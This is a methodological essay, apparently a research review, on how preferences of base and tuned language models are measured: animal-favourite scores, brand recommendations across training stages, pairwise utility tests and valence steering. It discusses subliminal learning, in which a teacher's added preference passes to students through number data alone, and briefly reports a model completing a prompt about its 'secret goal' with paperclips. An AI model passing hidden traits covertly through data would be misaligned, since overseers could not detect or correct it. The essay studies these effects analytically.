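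Tang and colleagues report averages over each set of openings but not the spread between individual openings, so readers can't tell whether a score reflects a broad tendency or one phrase. If 49 openings give an animal a probability of 0.5% and one gives it 26%, the average is 1.01%, about twice the typical value. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.54%, which is much closer to the typical value.

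### How far training moved the scores

Before training, Pythia-160M gave "dog" a probability of 0.97% on the second set of openings. The researchers trained 102 dog teachers from it with different settings, and 60 of them scored above 99%.

The students had trained only on numbers, but their scores rose too. The table shows averages for Pythia-160M on the test openings. The control students trained on numbers from a model without the added preference.

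| Animal | Control students | Students of a teacher that favours the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.1% | 73.0% |
| Cat | 0.2% | 44.6% |
| Lion | 1.4% | 57.7% |
| Pig | 0.5% | 32.9% |

Control students are necessary because training on numbers can itself change an animal's score. In one version of Pythia-160M, this training lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.82% to a median of 0.43%. When the prompts used to generate the numbers contained fewer examples, the median was 0.64%, and the other animals the researchers checked were also more probable than with the longer prompts. An animal's score therefore depends partly on how readily the model names any animal. If "dog" falls from 1.2% to 0.6% while "cat" falls from 0.8% to 0.4%, the model still favours dogs by three to two.

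Scores near the top of the scale are also hard to compare. Among the 60 teachers above 99%, the preference that reached their students ranged from about 4% to 97%. Log-odds would show differences between these teachers more clearly, since 99% corresponds to 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9.

### Common words and stock phrases

Unfinished sentences avoid the problems of letters, lists and instructions, but they introduce others, the most important of which is word frequency. "Dog" is a common word, so a model may give it a high probability in many sentences that could end with an animal, whether or not they express liking. This general advantage for common words largely cancels when Tang and colleagues compare students with controls, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know which animal an unmodified base model prefers.

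Restricting the candidates to single tokens makes the problem worse, because tokenizers tend to give frequent words their own tokens. The restriction excluded 52 of the 98 animals, and a model's highest-ranked animal could be one of them. Including them would require multiplying the probabilities of several tokens and correcting for length, as in text scoring. Reading only the first token would not distinguish names that begin with the same token. Even a single-token name can be ambiguous. The token " bear" also begins "bearish", and "the polar bear" adds nothing to the score for "bear" because "polar" comes first.

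Stock phrases are another problem. "The animal that speaks to my soul is the" may lead a model to name wolves because people write about wolves in that style. "Hands down, the greatest animal alive is the" sounds like the start of an argument about size or strength. The openings also measure different attitudes. A person might admire lions, want to be an eagle and ask a genie for a dog (the scenario in one opening). An average over all 50 openings combines these attitudes, so researchers should also report results for each type of opening.

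### A control sentence that does not express liking

Tang and colleagues' check with unrelated prompts used 20 openings such as "Two plus two is" and "The capital of France is". Across four animals and four base models, the target animal's probability rose by 29 to 47 percentage points on the preference openings and by 1.8 points on the unrelated ones. The combined probability of nine other animals fell by 1 or 2 points on the preference openings, so training had not simply made the students name animals more often.

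This check works for a preference that training has added. It can't separate liking from word frequency in an unmodified model, because every animal is an unlikely answer to an arithmetic question. A better control has the same grammar and also calls for an animal, but doesn't express liking, such as "The animal described in this chapter is the". A second control can express dislike instead. The probabilities in this example are invented.

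| Opening | Dog | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| My favorite animal is the | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| The animal described in this chapter is the | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| My least favorite animal is the | 1.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, "dog" is twice as probable as "elephant". But "dog" is nearly as probable in the other two rows, so most of its raw score has nothing to do with liking. "Elephant" is six times as probable after the favourable opening as after either control. The log-probability correction for wording, with the control sentence as the neutral text, gives scores of 0.18 for dogs and 1.79 for elephants. This correction can put a rare answer first, as with tea and absinthe, so a study should report the raw scores too.

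The reversed opening works only if the model responds to the word "least". A very small model may treat the two openings almost alike because they share most of their words. A researcher can check this with an animal that many people dislike. If "spider" is no more probable after "My least favorite animal is the" than after the favourable opening, the reversed opening is probably not a useful control for that model.

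### Whose favourite animal it is

Even with good controls, it isn't clear whose preference the sentence expresses. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how widely people love bears. The instructions for generating the documents ruled out lines such as "My favorite animal is". These documents about people in general still changed how the models completed first-person sentences. The probability of "bear" after the first-person test openings rose from 0.10% to 27.6% in Pythia-160M, and from 0.24% to 46.2% in Pythia-410M.

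In a related test, some documents expressed the fondness for bears in the first person and others in the third. The researchers measured preferences with both the usual openings and third-person ones such as "Widely regarded as the most beloved animal, the". Both kinds of opening showed the same pattern, and the preference for bears was strongest in teachers trained on first-person documents. The test used one animal and one small model, but it gives no sign that "my favorite animal" measures something separate from the model's estimate of popular taste.

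One would expect this from a model that has learned to continue other people's writing. In most of its training text, "my" refers to the person who wrote the document. A test opening doesn't name an author, so "my" refers to an implied narrator, and the model has to predict what that narrator would write from only a few words. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to the work of the writer Janus, argues more generally that language models usually lack enough information to identify which process produced a text.

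The implied narrators are also not a representative sample of people. Those who write "My favorite animal is the" probably include many schoolchildren, language learners and people introducing themselves on forums. If children write about lions more than adults do, "lion" will be a more likely completion for that reason alone.

The score is an average over the possible narrators, weighted by how probable each one is. A score of 40% could mean that 40% of the narrators are firm dog lovers, or that every narrator has a 40% chance of naming a dog. To tell these apart, a researcher could let the model name an animal and then add a second unfinished sentence to the same text. If the narrators have firm preferences, "dog" should be much more likely in the second sentence when the first animal was a dog, and much less likely when it was a cat. But base models also tend to repeat words from the prompt,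 so the second sentence would have to reveal the preference indirectly, for instance by leading to either a leash or a litter tray.

### Only a distribution over characters?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model, together with the program that samples from it, as a simulator that can produce many characters. At any point in a text, the simulator maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the words so far. They argue that a character, such as a narrator, can appear to have preferences, but the simulator has none "of its own, not even simulated versions".

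They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. When a language model outputs that it has thought of an object, it has not settled on one as a person would have, unless it has written the object down somewhere. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the new reply will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. On this view, a base model's favourite animal is also not settled in advance. Each sampled continuation can have a different narrator with a different favourite, and none of these narrators is the model's "true authentic voice".

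Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a similar position in *The Persona Selection Model*. They compare a base model to an author who has to work out what each character believes and wants. They think it makes sense to discuss the characters' values, but consider it "fraught" to attribute values to the model itself. However, they are unsure whether an AI assistant's goals all come from the character it plays or whether some could come from the underlying model.

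Marks and colleagues also give an example of an unfinished sentence that produced a stock answer. They began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a tuned model, with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and it continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that the model's later training had encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about dangerous AI, so the model had probably supplied a typical secret goal for a fictional AI. The sentence presupposes a secret goal, just as "My favorite animal is the" presupposes a favourite.

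Naming the model as the narrator therefore doesn't solve the problem. Given an opening such as "As a language model, my favorite animal is the", the base model will name an AI character's favourite, based on what its training text says about such characters. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes a base model's performance as an assistant as "pure roleplay". Advice sentences avoid the word "my", but they also have an implied writer.

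### A tendency across narrators

One can accept all of this and still argue that the distribution over characters is a measurable property of the model. A loaded die lands on six more often than a fair one, though it has no preferences. Similarly, if a base model gives "dog" a higher probability than "pig" across many neutral contexts, that is a stable fact about its weights. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has preferences, but their account doesn't imply that all characters or choices are equally likely. They also accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when the role-play has real effects.

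The results on subliminal learning support this reply, because the scores predicted something beyond the openings. Across the 102 dog teachers, a teacher's score explained about 74% of the variation in how the students ranked by acquired preference. The students trained only on their teacher's numbers, so the openings measured a property of the teacher that also affected very different text. But the researchers had deliberately given these teachers their preference, so the result doesn't show whether the much smaller leanings of an unmodified base model predict anything. In the experiments with invented documents, teachers with similar scores passed on very different amounts of preference, so the score left out something important.

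There is also evidence that models influence the characters they play. *ANIMASK* (2026) turns books and scripts into simulated worlds in which language models play the characters. Six models from different providers each replayed 40 stories, with similar results. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. If the assigned characters alone determined the endings, the endings should have varied more with the story. However, a replay also stopped when the story no longer moved forward, so some of the similarity may come from the simulation's rules. Long role-play with detailed characters is also only indirect evidence about how models complete single unfinished sentences with an unnamed narrator.

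The reply is weakest in its use of the word "neutral", because there is no natural population of contexts to sample from and every opening makes some narrators more likely than others. A tendency is therefore always relative to a set of contexts. Researchers can test how far it extends by placing the same opening after a recipe, a news report, a forum post and a page from a novel. If dogs remain more likely than pigs in every context, and the gap shrinks or reverses after "My least favorite animal is the", the model has a fairly general tendency to produce narrators who prefer dogs. If the order changes with the preceding text, the average describes the researcher's choice of contexts more than the model.

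## Brand recommendations followed from the base model to the finished one

The animal scores came from small base models before and after one round of extra training. Parikh followed brand choices through whole training sequences, from the base model to the finished assistant. When asked for advice, base models already leaned towards the brands that finished assistants recommend, but they leaned only weakly when choosing from a list.

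### Naming a brand and recommending one

Parikh began with 102 tuned models and 42 brand categories. The models typically answered Nike when told to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Other prompts used the verb "Choose". In a further two-turn test, the model first recommended some brands and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

The most common answer to "Name" differed from the most common answer to "Choose" in 14% of categories and from the most common answer to "Recommend" in 38% (16 categories). It also differed from the brand that models picked in the two-turn test in 26 categories. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because two halves of the "Name" answers had the same most common brand in every category. Rewording the request for a recommendation changed the most common brand in only 3 to 5 of 39 categories.

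The second turn was useful because models often avoid the question if it comes first. When Parikh asked directly which brand they would pick, without requiring a single name, 58% of replies named no brand, so that version measured refusal more than preference.

The named brands were market leaders, while most of the picked brands were niche or specialist, such as Sierra Nevada beer and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Parikh then used the tuned models' named and picked brands as the reference for the base models, so the results measure how far a base model agrees with tuned models. This comparison would miss a base model's favourite running shoe if it were neither Nike nor Brooks.

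### How base models complete advice

Three series of models had checkpoints from every stage: Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The Allen Institute trained all three, but Fortier, Chen and West (2026) point out in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that Tulu's base model is Meta's Llama 3.1. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 chose option 1 on nearly every opinion question in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

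Because a base model may not answer a request for advice, Parikh used unfinished sentences as prompts. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tulu's base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

Chrome had 10 mentions in the 20 samples after the second sentence, so Firefox could have had up to 10. With so few samples, a rise from 10 to 13 could easily be chance. The 16 categories in which the tuned models' recommended brand differs from their named brand provide better evidence. Advice wording raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of these categories, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 7 rises in 8 changes would occur about 3.5% of the time.

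The second sentence controls for how common each name is, but "well-known" also favors famous brands. Part of the difference may therefore come from that wording making Chrome more likely, rather than from the advice making Firefox more likely. A control that mentions neither fame nor quality, such as "The web browser on this computer is", would help separate the two effects.

Parikh also measured the effect of wording directly from probabilities, by comparing "Can you recommend..." with "Name...":

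shift = ln [P(picked | recommend) / P(named | recommend)] − ln [P(picked | name) / P(named | name)]

All three base models already showed this shift. In Tulu's base model the shift was 1.76, so asking for a recommendation multiplied the odds of the picked brand against the named one by about 5.8. The picked brand may still be the less likely of the two. If Nike is 12 times as probable as Brooks after "Name", a shift of this size leaves Nike about twice as probable.

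Fortier and colleagues also found that a base model can have a clear favourite answer under one prompt and a different one, or none, under another. They had three base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, complete metaphors such as "time is". The metaphors for time varied after a plain introduction. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of that introduction, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of Olmo's compared it to a thief. Giving three well-known metaphors as examples also produced strong favourites, but examples about nature moved the answers towards words such as "mist" and "seed".

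### The same list at every stage

Parikh needed a prompt that would work at every stage, because an advice sentence suits a base model but tuned models are trained to respond to requests. The model at each stage was given a list of three brands followed by "Which one would you pick?" The list contained the named brand, the picked brand and a third brand that the tuned models also recommended. Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability of each brand as the continuation.

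This shared opening makes a brand name the obvious continuation for a base model and keeps a tuned model from starting with a disclaimer or a comparison of the options. As with the animal sentences, the "I" in a base model's text is an implied speaker.

Parikh summed the log-probabilities of each name's tokens. Long names lose less from this than they would in ordinary text scoring. Once a model has produced the first part of a name on the list, the rest is usually easy to predict. The result for each pair is the picked brand's share:

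share = P(picked) / (P(picked) + P(named))

This calculation excludes the third brand and all other continuations. Base models favoured the brand at the top of the list, so Parikh showed each list in both orders. The table gives the average share over the 26 categories.

| Series | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Rise at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | about 76% | 24 points |
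| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | 69% | 11 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | about 73% | 16 points |

Reinforcement learning then left the shares about where DPO had put them. Tulu's, for example, ended at 68%.

### How much the base models lean

The base models' shares are all above 50%, but not by much. If the shares varied between categories with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 90% interval for the average of 26 categories would extend about 8 points either way. Tulu's 54% would then be compatible with no leaning, Olmo 3 7B's 58% would be borderline, and only the larger model's 63% would be clearly above 50%.

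The average also doesn't show how the preference varies across categories. A share of 58% could mean a slight preference for the picked brand in every category, or a firm preference for it in 15 categories and an equally firm preference for the market leader in the other 11. In the second case, the model would have strong and stable preferences that merely differ from those of the tuned models.

The bias towards the top of the list may make the base models look more indifferent than they are, because a strong position effect brings the average of two shares close to 50%, as the tea example showed. Averaging the log-odds would avoid this. A reversed question, such as "Which one would you avoid?", would also help.

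The small changes from base to SFT are harder to interpret than the changes from SFT to DPO, because the prompt format also switched from plain text to the chat template between base and SFT. The new format might have raised the picked brand's share while training lowered it, leaving almost no visible difference. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both stages used the chat template.

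For the 7B Olmo model, the step from base to SFT also covers more than one round of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) explain in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that its SFT stage started from another tuned model rather than the base model. That tuned model had already been trained on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning.

If SFT leaves the choice mostly unchanged, an experiment by Fortier and colleagues suggests this is because a small amount of SFT data can strengthen an existing association much more easily than it can create one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, with one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its later answers. When the metaphor compared the topic to a food, such as time to a sandwich, the model did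 not learn it. It learned food comparisons for time only after five to seven repetitions.

The public SFT data contained few brand recommendations, and most of them favoured the market leaders. Across the 26 categories, Parikh found 43 answers in Olmo's data that gave the named brand first and 8 that gave the picked brand first. In Tulu's data, the counts were 16 and 2.

### Whether the rise at DPO is a change of preference

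The shares could have risen at DPO without any change in how much the models favour the brands themselves. Suppose a model has, in log-odds, a content effect of 1 towards the picked brand and a position effect of 3 towards whichever brand comes first. Its share for the picked brand is 98% when that brand comes first and 12% when it comes second, which average 55%. If further training reduces only the position effect, to 0.5, the shares become 82% and 62%. The average rises by 17 points to 72%, and the increases in the table are about that size.

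DPO may also have raised the probability of choices the models already favoured. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the 7B Olmo series, SFT removed 38% of the base model's variety and DPO a further 23%. More extreme probabilities would raise an average share of 57% even if the model's favourite brand stayed the same in every category.

Two further tests make these explanations less likely. In the first, Parikh replaced the three-brand lists with recommendations that the SFT models themselves had written, keeping the 89 to 146 lists per series that mentioned both brands. On these lists, the picked brand's share started at 37% for Olmo 3 7B, 42% for Tulu and 45% for Olmo 3.1 32B. Because these shares were below 50%, greater certainty alone should have lowered them, but after DPO they rose to 51%, 51% and 58%.

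The other test used direct requests with no list, so there was no first place to favour. The shift from "Name" to "Can you recommend..." grew at DPO in all three series:

- Olmo 3 7B: by 0.36, with a 90% interval of 0.08 to 0.62
- Tulu 3 8B: by 0.76, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.20
- Olmo 3.1 32B: by 0.92, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.28

The most likely explanation is therefore a real shift toward the picked brands. The size of the preference is much less certain than its direction. On the SFT models' own lists, the two smaller models were almost evenly split between the picked brand and the market leader, even after DPO.

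The conclusion that SFT has little effect also depends on the test. During SFT, Olmo 3.1 32B's choices from the list did not move towards the picked brands, but its direct answers moved a lot.

Each base model's second choice was the picked brand in only 2 or 3 of the 26 categories, so DPO did not simply promote second choices. The preference data also contained few examples of the recommendations the models later made. In Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, Parikh found only four answers to requests for a recommendation that gave the picked brand first, three of them preferred and one marked as worse.

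Parikh suspects that the preference came from the models that judged which answers were better, which for Tulu was GPT-4o. When GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the base model's top choice, DPO moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. A similar test on the two Olmo series, with Qwen 3 32B as the teacher, found no clear shift.

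### Everyday categories

Parikh ran a related test on everyday things such as trees, smells and sauces. The tuned models answer ketchup when asked to name a sauce but pesto when asked to choose one, and their answers to "Name" and "Choose" differ in this way in 23 categories. The table compares the effect of wording in the Tulu series, in log-odds.

| Change of wording | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
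| From "Name" to "Can you recommend", for brands | 1.76 | 1.71 | 2.47 | 2.25 |
| From "Name" to "Choose", for everyday things | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

In Tulu's base model, using "choose" instead of the other verb raised the odds of the answer the tuned models chose by only about 8%. The choice of verb also made little difference in the other base models. In Olmo 3 7B, the probability of choosing pesto rose from 5% at the base stage to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while the probability of choosing ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

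The verb changed along with the subject, so this contrast doesn't prove that base models have clearer preferences about brands than about sauces. "Choose" was also the weaker verb for brands in the tuned models. Product advice is common on the web, so "recommend" points to a familiar kind of text, whereas "Choose a sauce" and "Name a sauce" could both come from the same worksheet. A fairer comparison would ask the base models to recommend a sauce.

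The everyday categories come from an earlier study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 105 tuned models with 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". For that prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". SFT seemed to matter most in that study. Olmo 3.1 32B gave the tuned models' most common answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO.

But these percentages came from sampled text, and the base model often gave no usable answer. So Parikh also compared the probabilities of the tuned models' top answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the most common of these first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT. Much of the apparent change at SFT was therefore in how readily the model answered.

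Word frequency doesn't fully explain the base models' rankings. Across 96 categories, the most popular of the 105 models' answers was also the most common in ordinary text only 14 times.

Some favourites seem to appear later in training. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 samples, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%.

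### When scored and written choices disagree

The shares in the brand study describe what a model would say after the words "I'd pick". To check whether they match ordinary replies, Parikh also let the tuned models write their own answers, five for each list the SFT models had produced. The table gives the picked brand's share.

| Series | Method | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Scored | 37% | 51% | 50% |
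| Olmo 3 7B | Sampled | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Scored | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Sampled | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Scored | 45% | 58% | 58% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Sampled | 46% | 61% | 61% |

The methods agree within a few points except for Olmo 3 7B after DPO, where scoring gives 51% and sampling gives 36%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this difference, because the standard error of the sampled figure would be at most about 5 points even if the five answers to each list were always identical and so counted as one.

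The fixed opening is a more likely cause. Without it, a tuned model may begin by describing the options or asking about the user's needs, and the brand it eventually recommends may not be the most probable one after "I'd pick". For this model, scoring shows the preference changing at DPO, while sampling shows almost no change until reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only tuned models, so it can't show how well the base models' scores would predict the brands they write.

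### Three related series

The three series share a developer and much of their training recipe, so their results are not independent. Two of them also share a base model family whose training already included instructions and responses, according to Ettinger and colleagues. That material may partly explain their base-stage shares of 58% and 63%. Tulu's base model comes from a different developer and had the lowest share, but one comparison can't establish the cause.

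In Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which comes from outside the Allen Institute, the picked brand's share rose from 58% in the base model to 79% in the finished one. This is some evidence for the overall change, but Parikh had no checkpoints from the stages in between, so it doesn't show whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning produced it.

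## Pairwise choice tests that include a base model

The brand lists compared products within one category. Other tests mix very different outcomes, such as receiving a pet, a tax reform or an asteroid impact, and use a model's pairwise choices to place them all on one scale. The best-known such test used only tuned models. Three later projects included a base model and found signs that base models represent much of what they would need to have preferences. It is less clear whether base models also make choices that match these representations, because none of the three projects asked a base model to choose in a format that suits it.

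### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 one-sentence outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and ended the prompt by telling it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they sampled ten replies to each prompt and combined the counts from both orders of the options.

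Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers tested only some of them. They chose the first round of pairs at random, then focused on pairs that seemed nearly tied and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a score and predicts the choices from the scores. Theirs is a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the utility of an outcome o varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so the probability of choosing x over y is

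P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a parrot has a mean utility of 0. The formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak 76% of the time if both variances are 1, and 92% of the time if both are 0.25. The softmax formula is similar, but its noise follows a Gumbel distribution with the same spread for every option.

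In a Thurstonian model, x beats y more than half the time only if μ(x) is greater than μ(y). The predicted choices therefore can't form a cycle, so the model will fit badly if a language model's choices contain many cycles. Mazeika and colleagues measured the fit by checking how often the utilities predicted the winner in held-out pairs. Larger language models had higher accuracy on this test and fewer cycles.

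The formula can also fit well when the choices show no preference. If a model always picks option A, averaging over both orders gives 50% for every pair, and the formula reproduces this exactly when all the outcomes have the same mean. The accuracy would be near chance, because no pair has a real winner. A study that applies the method to a base model should therefore report both the accuracy and how far the choices depart from 50%.

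### Why the method suits tuned models

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Their method relies on the models' ability to follow instructions, because the prompt asks for a one-letter reply and the researchers count how often the models give each letter.

A base model would need letter scoring and a few solved examples instead. The utility model would not have to change, because its only input is a probability for each pair.

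The study included no base models, which leaves one of its explanations untested. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. But chat models also go through similar fine-tuning. If large base models already had similar utilities, pretraining would be the more likely cause.

### Position bias as a sign of indifference

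Mazeika and colleagues conclude that position bias, where a model picks the same letter in both orders, is a strategy that models have learned for expressing indifference when they have to choose. In one example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked A whichever option came first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. They also found that averaging over both orders made the utility model considerably more accurate, as it should if "always A" means 50–50.

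Earlier sections described position bias differently, as a constant added to the effect of the content. That explanation predicts the same three results. The table below uses invented numbers, with a constant position effect of 2 in log-odds towards A.

| Money offered | Content effect towards the money | Log-odds of A, money first | Log-odds of A, car first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −3 | −1 | 5 | The car both times |
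| $3,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | A both times |
| $10,000 | 3 | 5 | −1 | The money both times |

The model in the table has no special way of expressing indifference. It even slightly prefers the $3,000, but this preference is too weak to overcome its bias towards A. A constant bias would also explain why averaging improves the fit, since averaging removes most of the bias.

The two explanations predict different position effects in log-odds. If picking A is a way of expressing indifference, the effect should be large for nearly tied options and shrink when the model has a clear preference. If the pull toward A is constant, the effect should be the same size for every pair. These predictions can be tested with the probabilities of the letters, even when all ten sampled replies are the same and counting them can't show the size of the effect.

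The indifference explanation is much less plausible for base models. A base model has not been trained to answer forced-choice questions, although its pretraining text may include some. Base models also show position bias on census questions about facts, where indifference makes little sense. When a base model always picks the same label, it is safer to conclude only that any leaning was weaker than the position effect.

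### Seven versions of one outcome

Utilities that fit one set of choices may not predict another. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes gradually better or worse. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it picks B over the improved A, but the improved A over the original A, its preferences form a cycle.

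The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-tier ladder for each outcome. On the website for *Incoherent Values?*, the ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes" runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. Of 146 ladders, the researchers kept the 100 that passed three checks by another model, GPT-5.5. In one check, GPT-5.5 had to put the shuffled tiers back in exactly the intended order.

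Each tier then competed against 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. For every ladder and fixed statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes the monotonicity test if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Each model produced 3,000 curves. Across 16 configurations, which include some models with reasoning turned on and off, an average of 59.5% passed. For instance, when the tuned GLM-4.5 chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death, it became less likely to choose the happiness when the happiness rose from tier 3 to tier 4, and again from tier 6 to tier 7. Yet when the tuned models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed.

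The monotonicity test can fail a curve for a small dip, but it passes flat curves. A model that always picks A would have a win rate of 50% at every tier, so all its curves would pass. The study therefore also reports how many curves have a statistically significant upward trend. The table shows both measures for some of the models. The last column gives R² for the closest curve that only rises or only falls, where 1 is a perfect fit.

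| Model | Curves that never fall | Significant upward trend | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% | 0.955 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.957 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning off | 71.9% | 89.6% | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 60.0% | 81.5% | 0.893 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 0.853 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% | 0.964 |

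Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the monotonicity test and the fewest upward trends. Its average win rate hardly changed between tiers, so flat curves probably account for part of its high score.

### What the base model's 10.1% means

GLM-4.5 Base is a base model, which Ajayi and colleagues describe as "a pre-training-only checkpoint scored by log-probability". It appears to have received no solved examples and the same prompt as the tuned models without reasoning, including the instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

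However, the base model was scored differently from the tuned models. The tuned models produced letters at a temperature of 0, so the ten trials in one order should nearly always give the same letter. Most of their win rates must then be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. A curve such as 0, 0, 50, 50, 100, 100, 100 passes easily because most of its steps are ties. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned the base model's log-probabilities into win rates. If they used the probabilities directly, ties would be rare, and a curve such as 41, 44, 47, 46, 52, 55, 58 would fail because of its one-point drop.

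In that case, 10.1% would even be a sign of order, because seven different numbers arranged at random are in increasing order only 0.02% of the time (1 in 5,040). The other two columns also suggest that the base model's choices followed the tiers. Among all 16 configurations, it had the second-highest share of upward trends and the second-highest R².

However, one sentence in the paper's appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but "wrongly-directed", which would mean that the model preferred the worse tiers. This conflicts with the 87.4%, because the trend test detects only upward trends, and with the main text, which describes generally rising curves for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. An upward trend is more likely, but only a correction from the researchers would settle the question.

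Another test used the tier and the identity of the fixed statement to predict choices that the researchers had held back. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome gets a higher prediction than one in which it didn't. The AUC for GLM-4.5 Base was 79%, and 59% after the researchers shuffled the tiers. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, the figures were 96% and 76%. Knowing the tier therefore added about 20 percentage points for both the base model and Opus, the highest-scoring tuned model. The test doesn't show whether a model chose the ladder's outcome more or less often as the tier rose, because either trend can produce a high AUC.

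The project's website presents the 10.1% as strong support for the view that base models are "superpositions of many possible personas", from which later training selects. But a mixture of coherent personas should pass the test. As with the narrators of the animal sentences, the model's win rate would be an average over the personas, weighted by how probable each one is. If every persona's win rate rises with the tier and the mixture stays the same, the average rises too. A curve can dip if the wording of a tier changes the mixture. For example, the top tier of the happiness ladder mentions laughter and tears, which might suggest a different kind of writer. A curve can also dip if the personas are incoherent, or if the model responds to some irrelevant feature of the wording. We can't tell from the 10.1% which of these causes is responsible.

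Ajayi and colleagues could not get the hardware to run the most useful control, which is comparing the tiers of each ladder directly in the base model. If the model reliably picked intense happiness over a flicker of contentment, whichever came first, its dips against the fixed statements would be better evidence of incoherence. If it failed on such easy pairs, the problem would more likely be the prompt.

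### Choices after an induced good or bad state

The ladder test changes the text of the options. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) instead kept the text the same and changed the model's internal state. Valence here means how good or bad a state is.

They began by finding a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They ran the model on short first-person passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and negative ones, such as dread and frustration. In one positive passage, a programmer's code works on the first try. The researchers averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. They then removed components that also varied strongly in neutral text. Adding the resulting vector to the activations makes the model's text more cheerful, and subtracting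 it makes the text gloomier. This technique is called steering.

In the main experiment, the model visits two meaningless places, such as Zone W6 and Zone N1, six times each and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steer it during its visits to one zone. They then turn the steering off and ask which zone it wants to continue in. The outcome is the log-odds of choosing the steered zone over the other.

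Steering can affect this choice through the words the model writes, since a gloomy description makes a zone less attractive. It can also act through the cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for later use. To separate the two, Berg and Kaiser had the model process the same text again without steering. Any effect that remains comes from the words, and the difference between the two runs comes from the cache. In another version, they steered the model only while it read descriptions it had written without steering, so the words could not reflect the steering.

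The hidden state affected the choice in five of seven tuned models. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised the log-odds of choosing the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53 with the same text. Random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects. The effect of positive steering changed sign when the question was which zone to avoid.

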